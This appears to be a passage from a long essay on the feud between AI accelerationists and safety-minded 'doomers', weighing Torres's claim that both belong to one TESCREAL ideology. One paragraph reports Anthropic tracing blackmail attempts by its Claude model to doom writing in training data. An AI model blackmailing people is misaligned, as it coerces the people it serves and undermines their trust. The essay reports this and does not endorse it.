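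Andreessen could reply that AGI is a large exception. If AI is what will speed up medicine, energy and everything else, then slowing AI slows all of them. That may be right about the effects of Shear's policy, but it isn't evidence of his attitude. Someone can want cheap energy and cures for diseases as much as Andreessen does and still think that developing AI at the present speed is too dangerous a way to get them. Shear now builds AI himself at a company called Softmax. In November 2025 Andreessen's firm, a16z, published an interview with him, *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), in which he argued that treating AGI as a tool, when it might be a being, could be catastrophic.

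Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a position between the camps. In November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, he published an essay advocating "d/acc". The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". He argues that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that people should speed up the second kind. Examples are vaccines, air filters that stop infections spreading indoors, and software that is hard to break into. If attacks become easy and defence stays hard, frightened people will accept a powerful central authority in exchange for protection. Better defences make both the attacks and the authority less likely, so libertarians who distrust regulators also have a reason to want them.

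Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and suspicion of central control, but he thinks AI calls for special care because it could become more capable than we are. In January 2025 he discussed giving governments the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would be a last resort if milder measures, such as making people legally liable for harm their AI causes, were not enough. "Decel" accurately describes that proposal but almost nothing else in his view of technology.

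The same knowledge often helps both attackers and defenders, which is a problem for d/acc. A program that finds flaws in software is useful to the company that wants to repair them and to the thief who wants to exploit them. In his essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen fears that science will one day discover what he calls recipes for ruin, cheap and simple ways for a small group to do catastrophic damage. Some of them may allow no defence. If so, d/acc can't help, and the only protection is not to develop the branch of science that leads to them.

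It is also hard to call Nielsen an enemy of technology. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, wrote a book on neural networks, and says he has devoted his life to science. When he began to fear that superintelligent AI might end in disaster, he found it "gut-wrenching" and thought about changing careers. He suggests a kinder explanation of the quarrel than either camp usually gives. He thinks physicists and chemists learn from their training how much destructive potential is hidden in matter, while economists learn about scarcity and so tend to find the fear less convincing. This explanation fits Andreessen, who argues from economics, but not Verdon, who is a physicist.

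### The insults of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 people in government were using the words too. That August, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had expected one AI model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the leading models had stayed close together. Sacks gave an argument, which most people who use the word don't. It counts against the fear of a single runaway system, but not against Nielsen's fear of what people might do with systems that obey them.

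A political campaign was apparently behind some of the insults that year. According to Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, an X account called "Doomers are dumb" began posting ordinary jokes in July 2025. In October it switched to AI and started arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", who had begun posting about AI on the same day and claimed to have quit his job to warn people about it. Lorenz and Johnston linked both accounts to Build American AI, a non-profit tied to a political fund with connections to OpenAI and Andreessen's firm. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that Jonathan Doomer's posts included a picture of an assault rifle. Johnston is not neutral, since he runs a group that campaigns against the AI industry's conduct. But if he and Lorenz are right, the doomers' opponents invented one of the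 people who best fitted the stereotype of a violent doomer.

In spring 2026 two internet personalities, Aella and Ronny Fernandez, invited applications for "Plz Don't Kill Us", a free month in Berkeley for people who wanted to make videos about the dangers of AI. Andreessen responded that the "inner party of AI doomerism" was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". The outer party, he wrote, was young people who "believe the propaganda and ruin their lives". He took the terms from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which an Inner Party rules and an Outer Party does its work. Verdon called the project a psyop factory and wrote that the anxiety it caused would be more dangerous than AI products. Clarke reproduces both posts.

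On his firm's podcast on 11 May 2026, Andreessen added that doomers help to cause the behaviour they fear. He pointed out that Anthropic had traced blackmail attempts by its AI model Claude to writing about AI doom in the training data. If that is correct, a model, unlike an ordinary appliance, can learn to blackmail people from text that nobody meant as an instruction, which is close to what safety researchers have been warning about.

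The insults multiplied in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow development of the most advanced systems, and Altman agreed with him. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, in the partisan newsletter Dossier, accused them of seeking a cartel. By then "doomer" covered both the heads of two companies building some of the world's most capable AI systems and people who wanted those companies to stop.

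### The charges behind the insults

In his "inner party" post, Andreessen accuses people of making a comfortable living from fear. Some organisations do pay people to worry about AI, and an all-expenses-paid month in Berkeley is a benefit. But many of these people could earn more by building AI. Zvi quotes an engineer, Robert O'Callahan, who left a Google team designing faster and cheaper AI chips because he thought progress was already too fast. Coxon resigned after three years of helping to train large models. Some people in the movement may still be after money, but if these men's fear were a fraud, greed would be a poor explanation for why they quit their jobs. Even Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* concedes that most doomers are sincere.

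The charge of secret funding mostly concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from June 2026, his money helps fund the Tarbell Center, which gives journalists an average of more than $7,600 per AI article it supports. But the newsletter took that figure from Tarbell's public accounts, and its piece opens by complaining about the funding disclosure at the end of such articles. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, a report from inside the residency that Andreessen attacked, also names MIRI as one of its funders. "Dark money" usually means political spending by groups that don't reveal their donors, and Lorenz and Johnston use the term for Build American AI.

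Open funding can still distort a debate. If one donor supports the researchers, the policy groups and some of the journalists, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since he may have chosen people who already agreed with him. Safety researchers can answer that many people who share their concern, including some who work for AI companies, don't depend on his money. That answer is sound, but it doesn't help a reader judge a particular report he paid for.

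In 2023, Andreessen compared believers in AI risk to an apocalyptic cult. Gazetteer SF reported in May 2026 that commenters on the Berkeley residency also used the word "cult". Duncan (2026), a software engineer, argues for this comparison at length in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Duncan says that the rationalist community produced stories of salvation, abusive psychological experiments and a fondness for autocracy, and that the public should know this before it trusts people from that community on AI.

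Yudkowsky had considered the danger long before, in a 2007 essay called *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*. He argued that any group with a strong purpose tends to drift towards treating doubters as enemies, and that its members have to keep working against this. The essay doesn't show that he solved the problem. A better reply to Andreessen is that the fear has spread well beyond any such group. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who made modern AI possible, signed the 2023 call for a pause after a long career in Montreal, far from the rationalist community. Even the worst facts about a community wouldn't help us judge whether an AI system could escape human control. They matter more to Duncan's question of whom to trust with power.

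The cult charge also doesn't distinguish the two camps. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) applies it to the belief that AGI is close and will solve humanity's problems. Her first example is SpaceX's pitch to investors. Critics have called e/acc a cult as well.

Andreessen's comparison with Baptists and bootleggers is more interesting than the other charges, because economists have taken it seriously as a theory of regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle introduced it in 1983 to explain laws in the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they got the customers when legal shops had to close. The bootleggers could not have defended the laws in public, but the Baptists did it for them. In Andreessen's version, the heads of AI companies are the bootleggers.

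The theory leaves open whether the danger is real, but it predicts who will gain from the rules, and one can check that by looking at whom they burden. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring governments into writing rules in its favour. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that a California law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A bootlegger would have wanted the law to burden those smaller companies and exempt the larger ones. The reply covers only that law, though, and a company could still gain from different rules later.

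Zvi answers the charge differently. AI companies discourage their employees from talking publicly about extinction, mostly through social pressure, so the most worried people keep resigning to speak. If the companies were using fear as marketing, they would encourage such talk. This is good evidence against the marketing theory but weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because a chief executive might want regulation and still prefer to choose the arguments for it himself. By September 2026 Amodei and Altman were both asking for outside checks on advanced AI. Dossier predicts that the cost of complying would drive out smaller firms. Their requests alone don't show that it would, because that depends on details such as which companies have to comply.

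### Why the hostility doesn't settle the question

The hostility is real. Andreessen and Verdon would hardly accuse their opponents of running a grift or doing something "evil" if they saw them as colleagues who estimate one risk differently. But they also describe many of these opponents wrongly, and an accurate description makes the two camps look closer. If safety researchers hated technology, their ideology would be different from Andreessen's. Shear and Bensinger defend themselves by saying that they favour acceleration in nearly everything except AGI, which gives Torres evidence that the two camps want much the same future.

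People often save their worst insults for groups that outsiders can barely tell apart from their own. From 1928 until the mid-1930s, the Communist International, which directed communist parties from Moscow, called social democrats "social fascists". The label was absurd, as the German social democrats showed when they voted against giving Hitler dictatorial powers in 1933. Both movements traced their ideas to Marx, but the communists wanted a revolution and the social democrats wanted to win elections. Historians can disagree about whether these were two ideologies or two branches of socialism, but they can't settle the question from the insults.

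## The argument that the quarrel is a family dispute

Torres thinks such hostility is normal between relatives. In the December 2023 essay for Truthdig, Torres called the conflict between accelerationists and longtermists a family dispute and added that "family disputes can be vicious". Torres names longtermists rather than effective altruists because many effective altruists care more about poverty or animals than about AGI.

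### The argument step by step

Torres doesn't number the steps, but the argument runs as follows:

1. Accelerationists and longtermists want nearly the same future.
2. Both grew out of the same earlier movements.
3. They disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to destroy humanity and what governments should do about it.
4. That disagreement is small beside what they share.
5. So they are variants of one movement.

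Torres describes the future both camps want as a very large population spread over many galaxies, drawing on the energy of whole stars and living at least partly as digital minds. Torres admits that the camps want it for different reasons. Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible, whereas longtermists want as much "value" as possible, which might mean pleasant experiences. Torres answers that using more energy may be the best way to create more value, so in practice both would build the same thing. The two goals would conflict if the energy went to machines that felt nothing, because a longtermist would think a galaxy of such machines worthless. But Torres quotes Verdon and a colleague as saying that the loss of consciousness from the universe would be the worst outcome of all, so they might also think it worthless.

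Torres argues for common origins partly by pointing to borrowed terms. Verdon named his company Extropic, after a term the extropians made popular, and has said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism. Yudkowsky's connection is closer, since he belonged to the early movement himself.

Torres describes two disagreements. Longtermists think AGI could kill everyone, while accelerationists think the chance is tiny or zero. Longtermists also want governments to regulate the companies trying to build AGI. Accelerationists think such rules would be pointless because they see no danger. Most are also libertarians who would object to the rules even if the danger were real. Accelerationists would rather publish advanced AI systems for anyone to use, so that a thousand good systems could restrain a bad one. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's argument that good people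 with guns stop bad people with guns.

Torres ends the essay by imagining that the camps would happily unite if they could get over their disagreement about risk. Whether they would depends on which camp changes its mind. Torres thinks most longtermists are libertarians who make an exception for AGI and a few other technologies. If they stopped fearing AGI, they would have no reason for that exception, and the two camps would agree about the state as well. But if accelerationists came to fear AGI, many would still trust the market more than a regulator to deal with it, so the camps would still disagree about government.

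Torres concedes that the differences are "not trivial" but finds far more points of agreement. A count like this can mislead because it gives every point the same weight. A couple may agree about food, music, money and where to live, but a disagreement about whether to have children may matter more than all of these.

The conclusion that the quarrel is a family dispute depends on both a shared vision of the future and shared origins. Dolphins look a lot like sharks but are much more closely related to cows. Similarly, if accelerationists had arrived at their hopes without any contact with transhumanists, it would be odd to call them family. Torres is therefore right to argue for both.

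The conclusion is also broader than the comparison that supports it. Most of the essay compares Verdon's e/acc with the writings of three longtermist philosophers, Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, but it ends by calling all "doomers" and "accelerationists" variants of the TESCREAL movement. That includes people who fear AI but aren't longtermists, such as Bengio, and accelerationists who don't care about thermodynamics, such as Andreessen. Torres does point out that Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile, and suggests that he worries about existential risks as much as longtermists do and merely thinks that decels are the greater threat, even though he lists "existential risk" among his enemies. A simpler reading is that he dislikes the concept and the people who use it.

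### An inch apart on the map

Torres illustrates how small the disagreement is with an imaginary map of ideologies, five feet wide and five feet high. Accelerationism and effective altruism are about an inch apart on it, so they look like a single point from five steps back. AI ethics is about three feet from both.

In the image, the disagreement is small compared with the distance between both groups and AI ethics. Accelerationists and safety researchers notice the inch between them because they spend their time arguing with each other, while Gebru, who works on AI ethics, looks at them from three feet away. But Torres doesn't say how to measure these distances. A simple method would be to ask each group the same questions and count how often two groups disagree. Here are six questions, with the answers one might expect from a typical member of each group.

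| Question | Safety researchers | Accelerationists | AI ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it be good for people to settle other planets? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would it be good to go far beyond human biology? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Will AGI probably arrive within a few decades? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a serious risk that AI will kill everyone? | Yes | No | No |
| Should governments restrict the most powerful AI systems? | Yes | No | Yes |
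| Should the law require outside tests of those systems? | Yes | No | Yes |

Many real people would answer differently, but the table is good enough to show the problem. Safety researchers disagree with accelerationists on three questions and with AI ethics researchers on four, so they are somewhat closer to the accelerationists, as Torres thinks. If we leave out the questions about other planets and human biology, safety researchers still disagree with accelerationists on three questions but with AI ethics researchers on only two, so they are now closer to the AI ethics researchers, though their views haven't changed. Splitting or merging questions can also change the result. The last two are so similar that one might count them as one, and then, with planets and biology still left out, safety researchers are equally far from both groups.

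Matching Torres's three feet to one inch by this method would take about 36 disagreements with AI ethics for every disagreement between the two camps. The map is only an image, so the exact figure doesn't matter, but Torres's argument does need roughly those proportions. They hold only if most of the questions are about the far future or whether AGI is coming. A historian of ideas about human extinction would naturally ask those questions, while a legislator about to vote on a bill would ask about restrictions and tests.

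### Four reasons for calling it a bundle

The TESCREAL acronym has no letter for e/acc. Torres thinks it doesn't need one, just as it doesn't need a "D" for "doomer", because both are variants of a movement the acronym already covers. Whether that is right depends partly on why the seven movements belong together. Gebru and Torres say the seven share four properties, which the human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal lists in her 2025 summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

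The first reason to call the quarrel a family dispute is that the seven TESCREAL ideologies share a history and members. All seven are closely connected to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and many people belong to several of them. Jaiswal gives Altman and Musk as examples. In the June 2023 essay for Truthdig, Torres compared the seven to towns that have grown into one another until nobody can find the borders.

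Gebru and Torres also say that the movements share an eschatology, a doctrine about humanity's final fate, in which AGI leads to utopia if it goes well and apocalypse if it doesn't. This describes Bostrom better than it describes Andreessen, who expects something close to utopia and dismisses the apocalypse. The bundle as a whole could still have this doctrine if each camp contributed half of it, but then not all of its members would believe the whole doctrine.

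The remaining properties are discriminatory attitudes and influence. As evidence of the first, Gebru and Torres cite a preoccupation with IQ, which they trace to early eugenicists, and support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence they regard as scientific racism. By influence they mostly mean money, and they say eight current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That is a good reason to pay attention to the bundle, but shared funding is not a reason to think its parts belong together.

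In Jaiswal's summary, Andreessen appears in the paper as part of that list of billionaires, alongside Moskovitz, who funds safety research, and Buterin, who is somewhere between the camps. Jaiswal describes the men on the list as subscribing to the bundle's ideologies "and/or their techno-utopian vision of the future". The "and/or" makes it much easier to include Andreessen, since he only has to share the vision and needn't be an effective altruist or a longtermist. Jaiswal reports no separate argument for including accelerationists in the bundle, so on her account the paper assumes that they belong. Torres had published the argument for including them in Truthdig four months before the paper appeared.

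The paper's main thesis doesn't depend on the answer. Gebru and Torres want to explain why companies are trying to build AGI, and they acknowledge that many people who work on it don't hold these views. If Andreessen turned out not to belong in the bundle, the ideas of the other seven billionaires might still be driving the race to build AGI.

### Why AI ethics researchers want to group them

Gebru and Torres classify these ideologies as part of an argument that the pursuit of AGI is hurting people now. It produces systems that nobody can properly test, and it uses a great deal of energy. Companies that describe AI as if it were a person can avoid responsibility for what they do to workers and users. A company that says it is protecting humanity from a future AGI can present itself as a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products. In this account, a warning that AGI may kill us helps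 the industry almost as much as a promise that it will save us, because both lead the public to believe that the companies are about to create something with godlike powers.

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some other researchers in the field attribute the focus on extinction to the social position of the people worried about it. They argue that elites are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does too, so elites notice the risk of extinction and overlook harms that fall mainly on minorities. Some also argue that the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the legitimacy of alignment research. Self-interest may explain why some people worry about extinction, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

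The charge is more serious if safety researchers have helped to start the race they warn about. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies Gebru and Torres's account to Black people's exclusion from AI safety, argues that the threat of apocalypse drives members of the bundle to develop AGI first instead of stopping them from developing it. If you think someone will build AGI soon, and that a careless builder would kill everyone, you have a reason to build it first.

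Some evidence suggests that people have reasoned this way. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, published in May 2026, reports that Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's researchers later left because they thought the company wasn't careful enough, and founded Anthropic with money from backers linked to effective altruism. So fear of AGI has helped to create at least one of the companies racing to build it. But people can bring about something they oppose. Yudkowsky wants both companies to stop, and his part in their history doesn't make him an accelerationist.

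In Prospect in January 2024, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman used the TESCREAL label critically, as Gebru and Torres do. He thinks the argument between doomers and accelerationists looks esoteric, if not insane, to anyone who doesn't know the ideas behind it. His example is MacAskill's concern for people in the distant future. If even a small chance of losing those people matters as much as climate change, then present harms such as biased algorithms and environmental damage can start to seem acceptable. Zuckerman nonetheless treats both camps as sincere.

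In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism are superficial philosophical cover for the industry's usual greed. Both assume that superhuman AI is coming soon. Someone who has just heard that AI might turn everyone into paperclips, or cure every disease, is unlikely to ask about the badly paid workers who label its training data. White thinks this is convenient for people who stand to profit from AI, and she objects to reporters who present the subject as a contest between these two groups when there are "far more than two sides".

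White goes too far when she says that the people who want AI slowed still push to develop it, which is true of Anthropic but not of Yudkowsky. Her explanation also competes with Torres's view that profit and ideology both drive the race to AGI. If the philosophies are only a cover for greed, they aren't driving the race, and it matters less whether they are one ideology or two. The claim about distraction could be true either way, but it is an empirical claim. People who start to worry about extinction may pay less attention to biased algorithms, or they may pay more attention to everything about AI.

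Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the First Monday issue, had the same worry about who gets to set the subject. In their introduction, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), they argue that a small group of industrialists seems to limit what mainstream computer science journals can publish. They call shaping the discussion of AI "itself a form of power". If they are right, a debate that offers the public a choice between Yudkowsky and Andreessen leaves out Gebru, and grouping the two men under a single name is one way to bring her back into the discussion.

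One can share much of this complaint without dismissing long-term risk. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They say they take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter, but they object to treating AGI as the only thing worth discussing. They don't use the word TESCREAL, but they say in a note that accelerationist rhetoric shares longtermism's "future-oriented ends", citing Andreessen's manifesto as an example. Their agreement with Torres on this point gives it some support because their own argument didn't need it, though they don't defend it.

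Loi and colleagues accuse people in both camps of technological determinism, here meaning the view that AGI is inevitable and governments can decide only how to prepare for it, not whether they want it. The criticism groups the camps together, but Yudkowsky is an awkward example. They cite his call for a shutdown as determinism with a pessimistic tone, even though the call implies that he thinks governments can stop AGI.

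Their other main criticism is that calculations like Bostrom's don't account for human rights and rest on a probability that is only somebody's judgement, since there are no past AGIs to base it on. This hardly applies to Andreessen, who doesn't argue from such calculations. Loi and colleagues add that the calculations may even get long-term risk wrong. Rights violations could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone, but longtermists may overlook this because such a long chain of causes is hard to model.

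### Three objections to the label

In June 2023, before Torres had written about e/acc, Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes called the attack on TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory. They argued that it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes, for example, is a transhumanist who wants a democratic state to make enhancement safe and available to everyone, while the extropians wanted to leave it to the market.

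The word "conspiracy" is unfair if it means a secret plan, because Torres's evidence consists of books, manifestos and interviews that the people concerned willingly published. The word is fairer as a complaint about how much the theory is supposed to explain. Torres wrote in June 2023 that little of what is now happening in AI "makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework". That is hard to believe of an industry with so much money to make, though Torres concedes in the same essay that profit plays a part.

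Torres can answer the point about incompatible tenets by saying that a bundle, unlike a creed, can include groups that disagree. Hughes and Bostrom co-founded the institute that published Hughes's objection, so the overlap in membership that Torres describes was real in Hughes's case. But if the bundle has room for socialists and libertarians, and for people who want AI stopped and people who want it sped up, then knowing that someone is a TESCREAList barely helps predict what they will do.

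Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made his objection as a joke on a podcast in December 2024. "I've never in my life met a cosmist," he said, adding that apparently he was great friends with them. He knows many rationalists and effective altruists, so if he has never met a cosmist, there can't be many among them. This weakens the claim that the seven communities overlap more than the claim that their ideas do, because someone can hope to copy minds into computers and settle the galaxy without having heard the word "cosmism". If Torres replied that Habryka's friends are cosmists without knowing it, the "C" would add nothing to the "T", since transhumanists already hoped for those things.

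Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI, told Religion News Service in 2026 that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He also said that few scholars have seriously engaged with it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the idea is fairly new and increasingly used. Torres thinks that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement Torres considers so dangerous and so often racist.

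That reply defends the tone but not the history. In 1955, more than thirty years before the extropians organised, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop on machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. If that ambition has driven the field ever since, the TESCREAL movements may have joined the pursuit of AGI rather than started it. Torres might say that a scientific ambition doesn't explain why investors are now spending so much on AGI, or why some of the people involved talk about immortality. Lazar's complaint is about what drives the race, so someone could accept it entirely and still think accelerationists and longtermists are closely related.

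### A "clash of eschatologies"

The quarrel had grown uglier by the spring of 2026. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear responsibility for violence by their followers. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and put some of the blame on accelerationists. Torres still described the quarrel to Religion News Service as a dispute among relatives "who share most everything else". According to the article, Torres sees TESCREAL as a secular religion big enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies".

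The argument's premise is that both camps hope for nearly the same future. The phrase is consistent with that premise even though a doomer expects everyone to die and an accelerationist expects abundance, because people can share a hope and disagree about whether it will come true. A Christian who expects to go to hell believes in the same heaven as one who expects to be saved. The argument therefore still holds, at least for doomers who do hope for that future. It doesn't cover a mother who fears that AI will kill her children and has never thought about other galaxies, since she shares the doomers' fear but not their hope.

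Torres has changed the account of the disagreement a little further, from one about risk and the role of the state in 2023 to one about timing in the 2026 article. In the later version, many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence in the near future, while followers of e/acc think it is. This makes the disagreement sound smaller, but people who want to wait until society is ready also disagree with e/acc about whether it is safe to go ahead now.

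In the same interview, Torres said that even in the best case, the race to AGI ends with our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". This helps to explain why the disagreement looks small to Torres. If Torres is right, both the future Yudkowsky hopes for and the one he fears would end in humanity's elimination, and it would matter much less whether people followed him or Andreessen. Brennan, a rationalist as well as a critic of the label, thinks this gets Yudkowsky badly wrong and describes him as one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met. Brennan thinks a digital copy with the same memories, personality and preferences could still be the same person. In that case, humanity would have survived in a galaxy of uploaded people, and Yudkowsky's dispute with the accelerationists would be about whether everyone lives or dies.

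## What makes a set of beliefs one ideology

High stakes in a disagreement don't show that the two sides have different ideologies, any more than mutual hatred does. Yudkowsky and the accelerationists could share an ideology even if Brennan is right that they are arguing about whether everyone lives or dies. In August 1914, Europe's socialists argued about whether to support a war that went on to kill millions, and historians still call both sides socialists.

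At least four things might make two sets of beliefs one ideology. People may have developed them from the same source. They may rest on the same premises. People who hold some of the beliefs may tend to hold the rest. Or the people who hold them may want the same things done. Two sets of beliefs can meet some of these criteria without meeting all of them.

### Common descent

Torres's phrase "family dispute" suggests common descent, but philosophers also use "family" in a sense that comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. He looked for a feature that all games share and found none. Some games have winners, some need skill and some need several players. He compared these overlapping similarities to those within a family, where some members share a build and others an eye colour or a way of walking, and called them family resemblances.

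Overlap between groups' beliefs is easy to find. This weakens one possible defense of the TESCREAL bundle, that its members have many overlapping beliefs even though they have no single belief in common. Suppose four groups hold the beliefs ABC, BCD, CDE and DEF. Each group shares two beliefs with the next, but the first and the last share none. With enough steps like these, one could connect groups with very different ideologies.

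Shared descent could stop the chain of resemblances. Philosopher Heather Gert's *Family resemblances and criteria* (1995) points out that the Churchills resemble one another because they belong to the same family, not the other way around. For Gert, resemblance is excellent but fallible evidence of membership. A stranger can look like Winston, and a son can look like nobody else in the family. If she is right, similar hopes are a reason to suspect that two groups are related, and their history can confirm it. But groups with a shared history would still count as related even if they no longer agreed about anything.

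People who criticize an idea for its ancestry often commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are poor evidence about molecules, but benzene does have a ring. Likewise, even if Gebru and Torres are right that transhumanism grew out of eugenics, we would still have to ask whether there is anything wrong with wanting to live to 200.

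Descent is still good evidence in some cases. If I believe it is noon only because of a clock on the wall, and I learn that the clock stopped yesterday, I have lost my reason for the belief, although it may really be noon. Descent can also help us guess what people believe when they haven't told us, since people often adopt many beliefs from the same teacher or group. Such guesses are much less useful once we can read what people think, and Andreessen and Yudkowsky have published so much that we seldom need to guess from their intellectual ancestry.

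Some similarities are also better evidence of descent than others. Scholars work out which medieval manuscripts share a source by looking for shared mistakes. Two scribes who left out the same line probably worked from the same copy, whereas scribes who wrote it correctly may have used different ones. For the same reason, Verdon's choice of the name Extropic is better evidence of a link to the extropians than his hope for a richer civilisation, which plenty of people have shared without ever hearing of extropianism.

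### Common premises

Brennan argues that the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Andreessen depends on assumptions that both men make. Brennan lists four:

1. Human minds aren't special or unique.
2. The future is going to get very strange very quickly.
3. AI is one of the technologies that matter most to how the future goes.
4. Intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

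Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to America's main political parties. Republicans and Democrats seem to agree about little, but a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that both parties think citizens should choose their leaders by voting, that people may criticise those in charge, and that the same laws should apply to everyone. You would need the term "liberal democracy" to explain what the parties share. Brennan thinks many people in Silicon Valley also share a worldview, and often don't notice it because they mostly talk to one another. Americans learn about liberal democracy in school, but a reader can easily come across Yudkowsky or Andreessen without knowing anything about transhumanism.

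Brennan concedes a lot to Torres, accepting that the shared assumptions exist, that they are controversial and that the TESCREAL label can help a confused outsider see them. Brennan also grants that many people find the TESCREAList future unappealing, and thinks the discussion should include more people who didn't read science fiction obsessively at 16.

Brennan objects that Torres rarely distinguishes the premises of a conversation from the beliefs of the people having it. An atheist can argue with a priest about why a good God would allow earthquakes. The conversation presupposes God, but the atheist doesn't believe in him. Brennan's own example is an effective altruist who accepts the arguments for worrying about advanced AI but rejects transhumanism and extropianism, a combination Brennan says is not uncommon. According to Brennan, Torres writes as if everyone who believes one of the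 seven ideas believes the rest.

The objection is stronger for some of the four assumptions than for others. Yudkowsky and Andreessen's quarrel depends on the assumption that AI will matter enormously, because otherwise they would have little to argue about. But that assumption isn't distinctive, since a trade unionist or a general may also hold it. The quarrel doesn't depend on the assumption that humanity should settle space. Even if both men want to settle other galaxies, someone who thinks humanity should stay on Earth forever can take either man's side on whether AI will kill everyone.

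Torres could reply that the analogy with the two parties supports the opposite conclusion. A monarchist who objects to elections has good reason to criticise Republicans and Democrats together, and needn't care which of them wins. A premise can also be very important even if nobody mentions it. In *Ideology*, the political theorist Michael Freeden (2023) observes that the convention that leaders step down when they lose an election was so ingrained in liberal democracies that it became an issue only when Donald Trump tried to hang on to power. But the monarchist would be wrong to blame the Democrats for a Republican tax cut. Critics can fault two groups for a premise they share, but not for what only one of them adds to it.

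### Constraint

Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, thought people had used the word "ideology" in too many ways for it to be very useful. He wrote about "belief systems" instead, and said that constraint holds them together. In its simplest form, constraint is how well we can predict a person's other beliefs from one we already know. For example, an American of his time who opposed expanding Social Security probably also opposed a steeply progressive income tax.

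Logic explains only a little of why beliefs go together. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less revenue and have a healthier budget, but in most cases a person could hold one of the beliefs and reject the others. Converse's example is the Shakers, a religious sect who dressed plainly, practised celibacy and kept away from the secular world. They also prized machines and invented a prototype of the washing machine, although a visitor who knew the Amish would expect them to dislike machines.

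Converse thought beliefs go together mainly for social reasons. A few people combine ideas into a package and others adopt it, often learning that two ideas belong together without learning why. The packages also change. The American temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol, seemed by 1964 to belong naturally with the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. So even if most people who fear AI were longtermists today, that wouldn't show that the fear depends on longtermism.

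To see what constraint would mean for the TESCREAL bundle, imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 are in the bundle. The numbers are invented.

| Group | People | Expect AGI within 20 years | Support regulation of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers in the bundle | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Accelerationists in the bundle | 100 | 90 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 240 | 400 |

Membership of the bundle is a useful clue to whether someone expects AGI. If you know nothing about each person, your best guess is always "no", which is right for 580 people. If you know who is in the bundle, your best guess is "yes" for members and "no" for everyone else, which is right for 180 members and 560 others, or 740 people in all.

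With no other information, a guess about whether a person supports regulation will be right half the time, because exactly 500 of the 1,000 people do. Knowing who is in the bundle doesn't help, because half of its members support regulation too. But knowing which camp each member belongs to raises the number of correct guesses about the 200 members from 100 to 190.

The bundle therefore has constraint for one belief and none for the other, although the people are the same. The result also depends on the size of each camp. If the bundle had 160 safety researchers and 40 accelerationists, and opinion within each camp stayed the same, 154 of its 200 members would support regulation. "TESCREAList" would then be a fairly good clue that someone wanted AI regulated, even though the camps would disagree as much as before.

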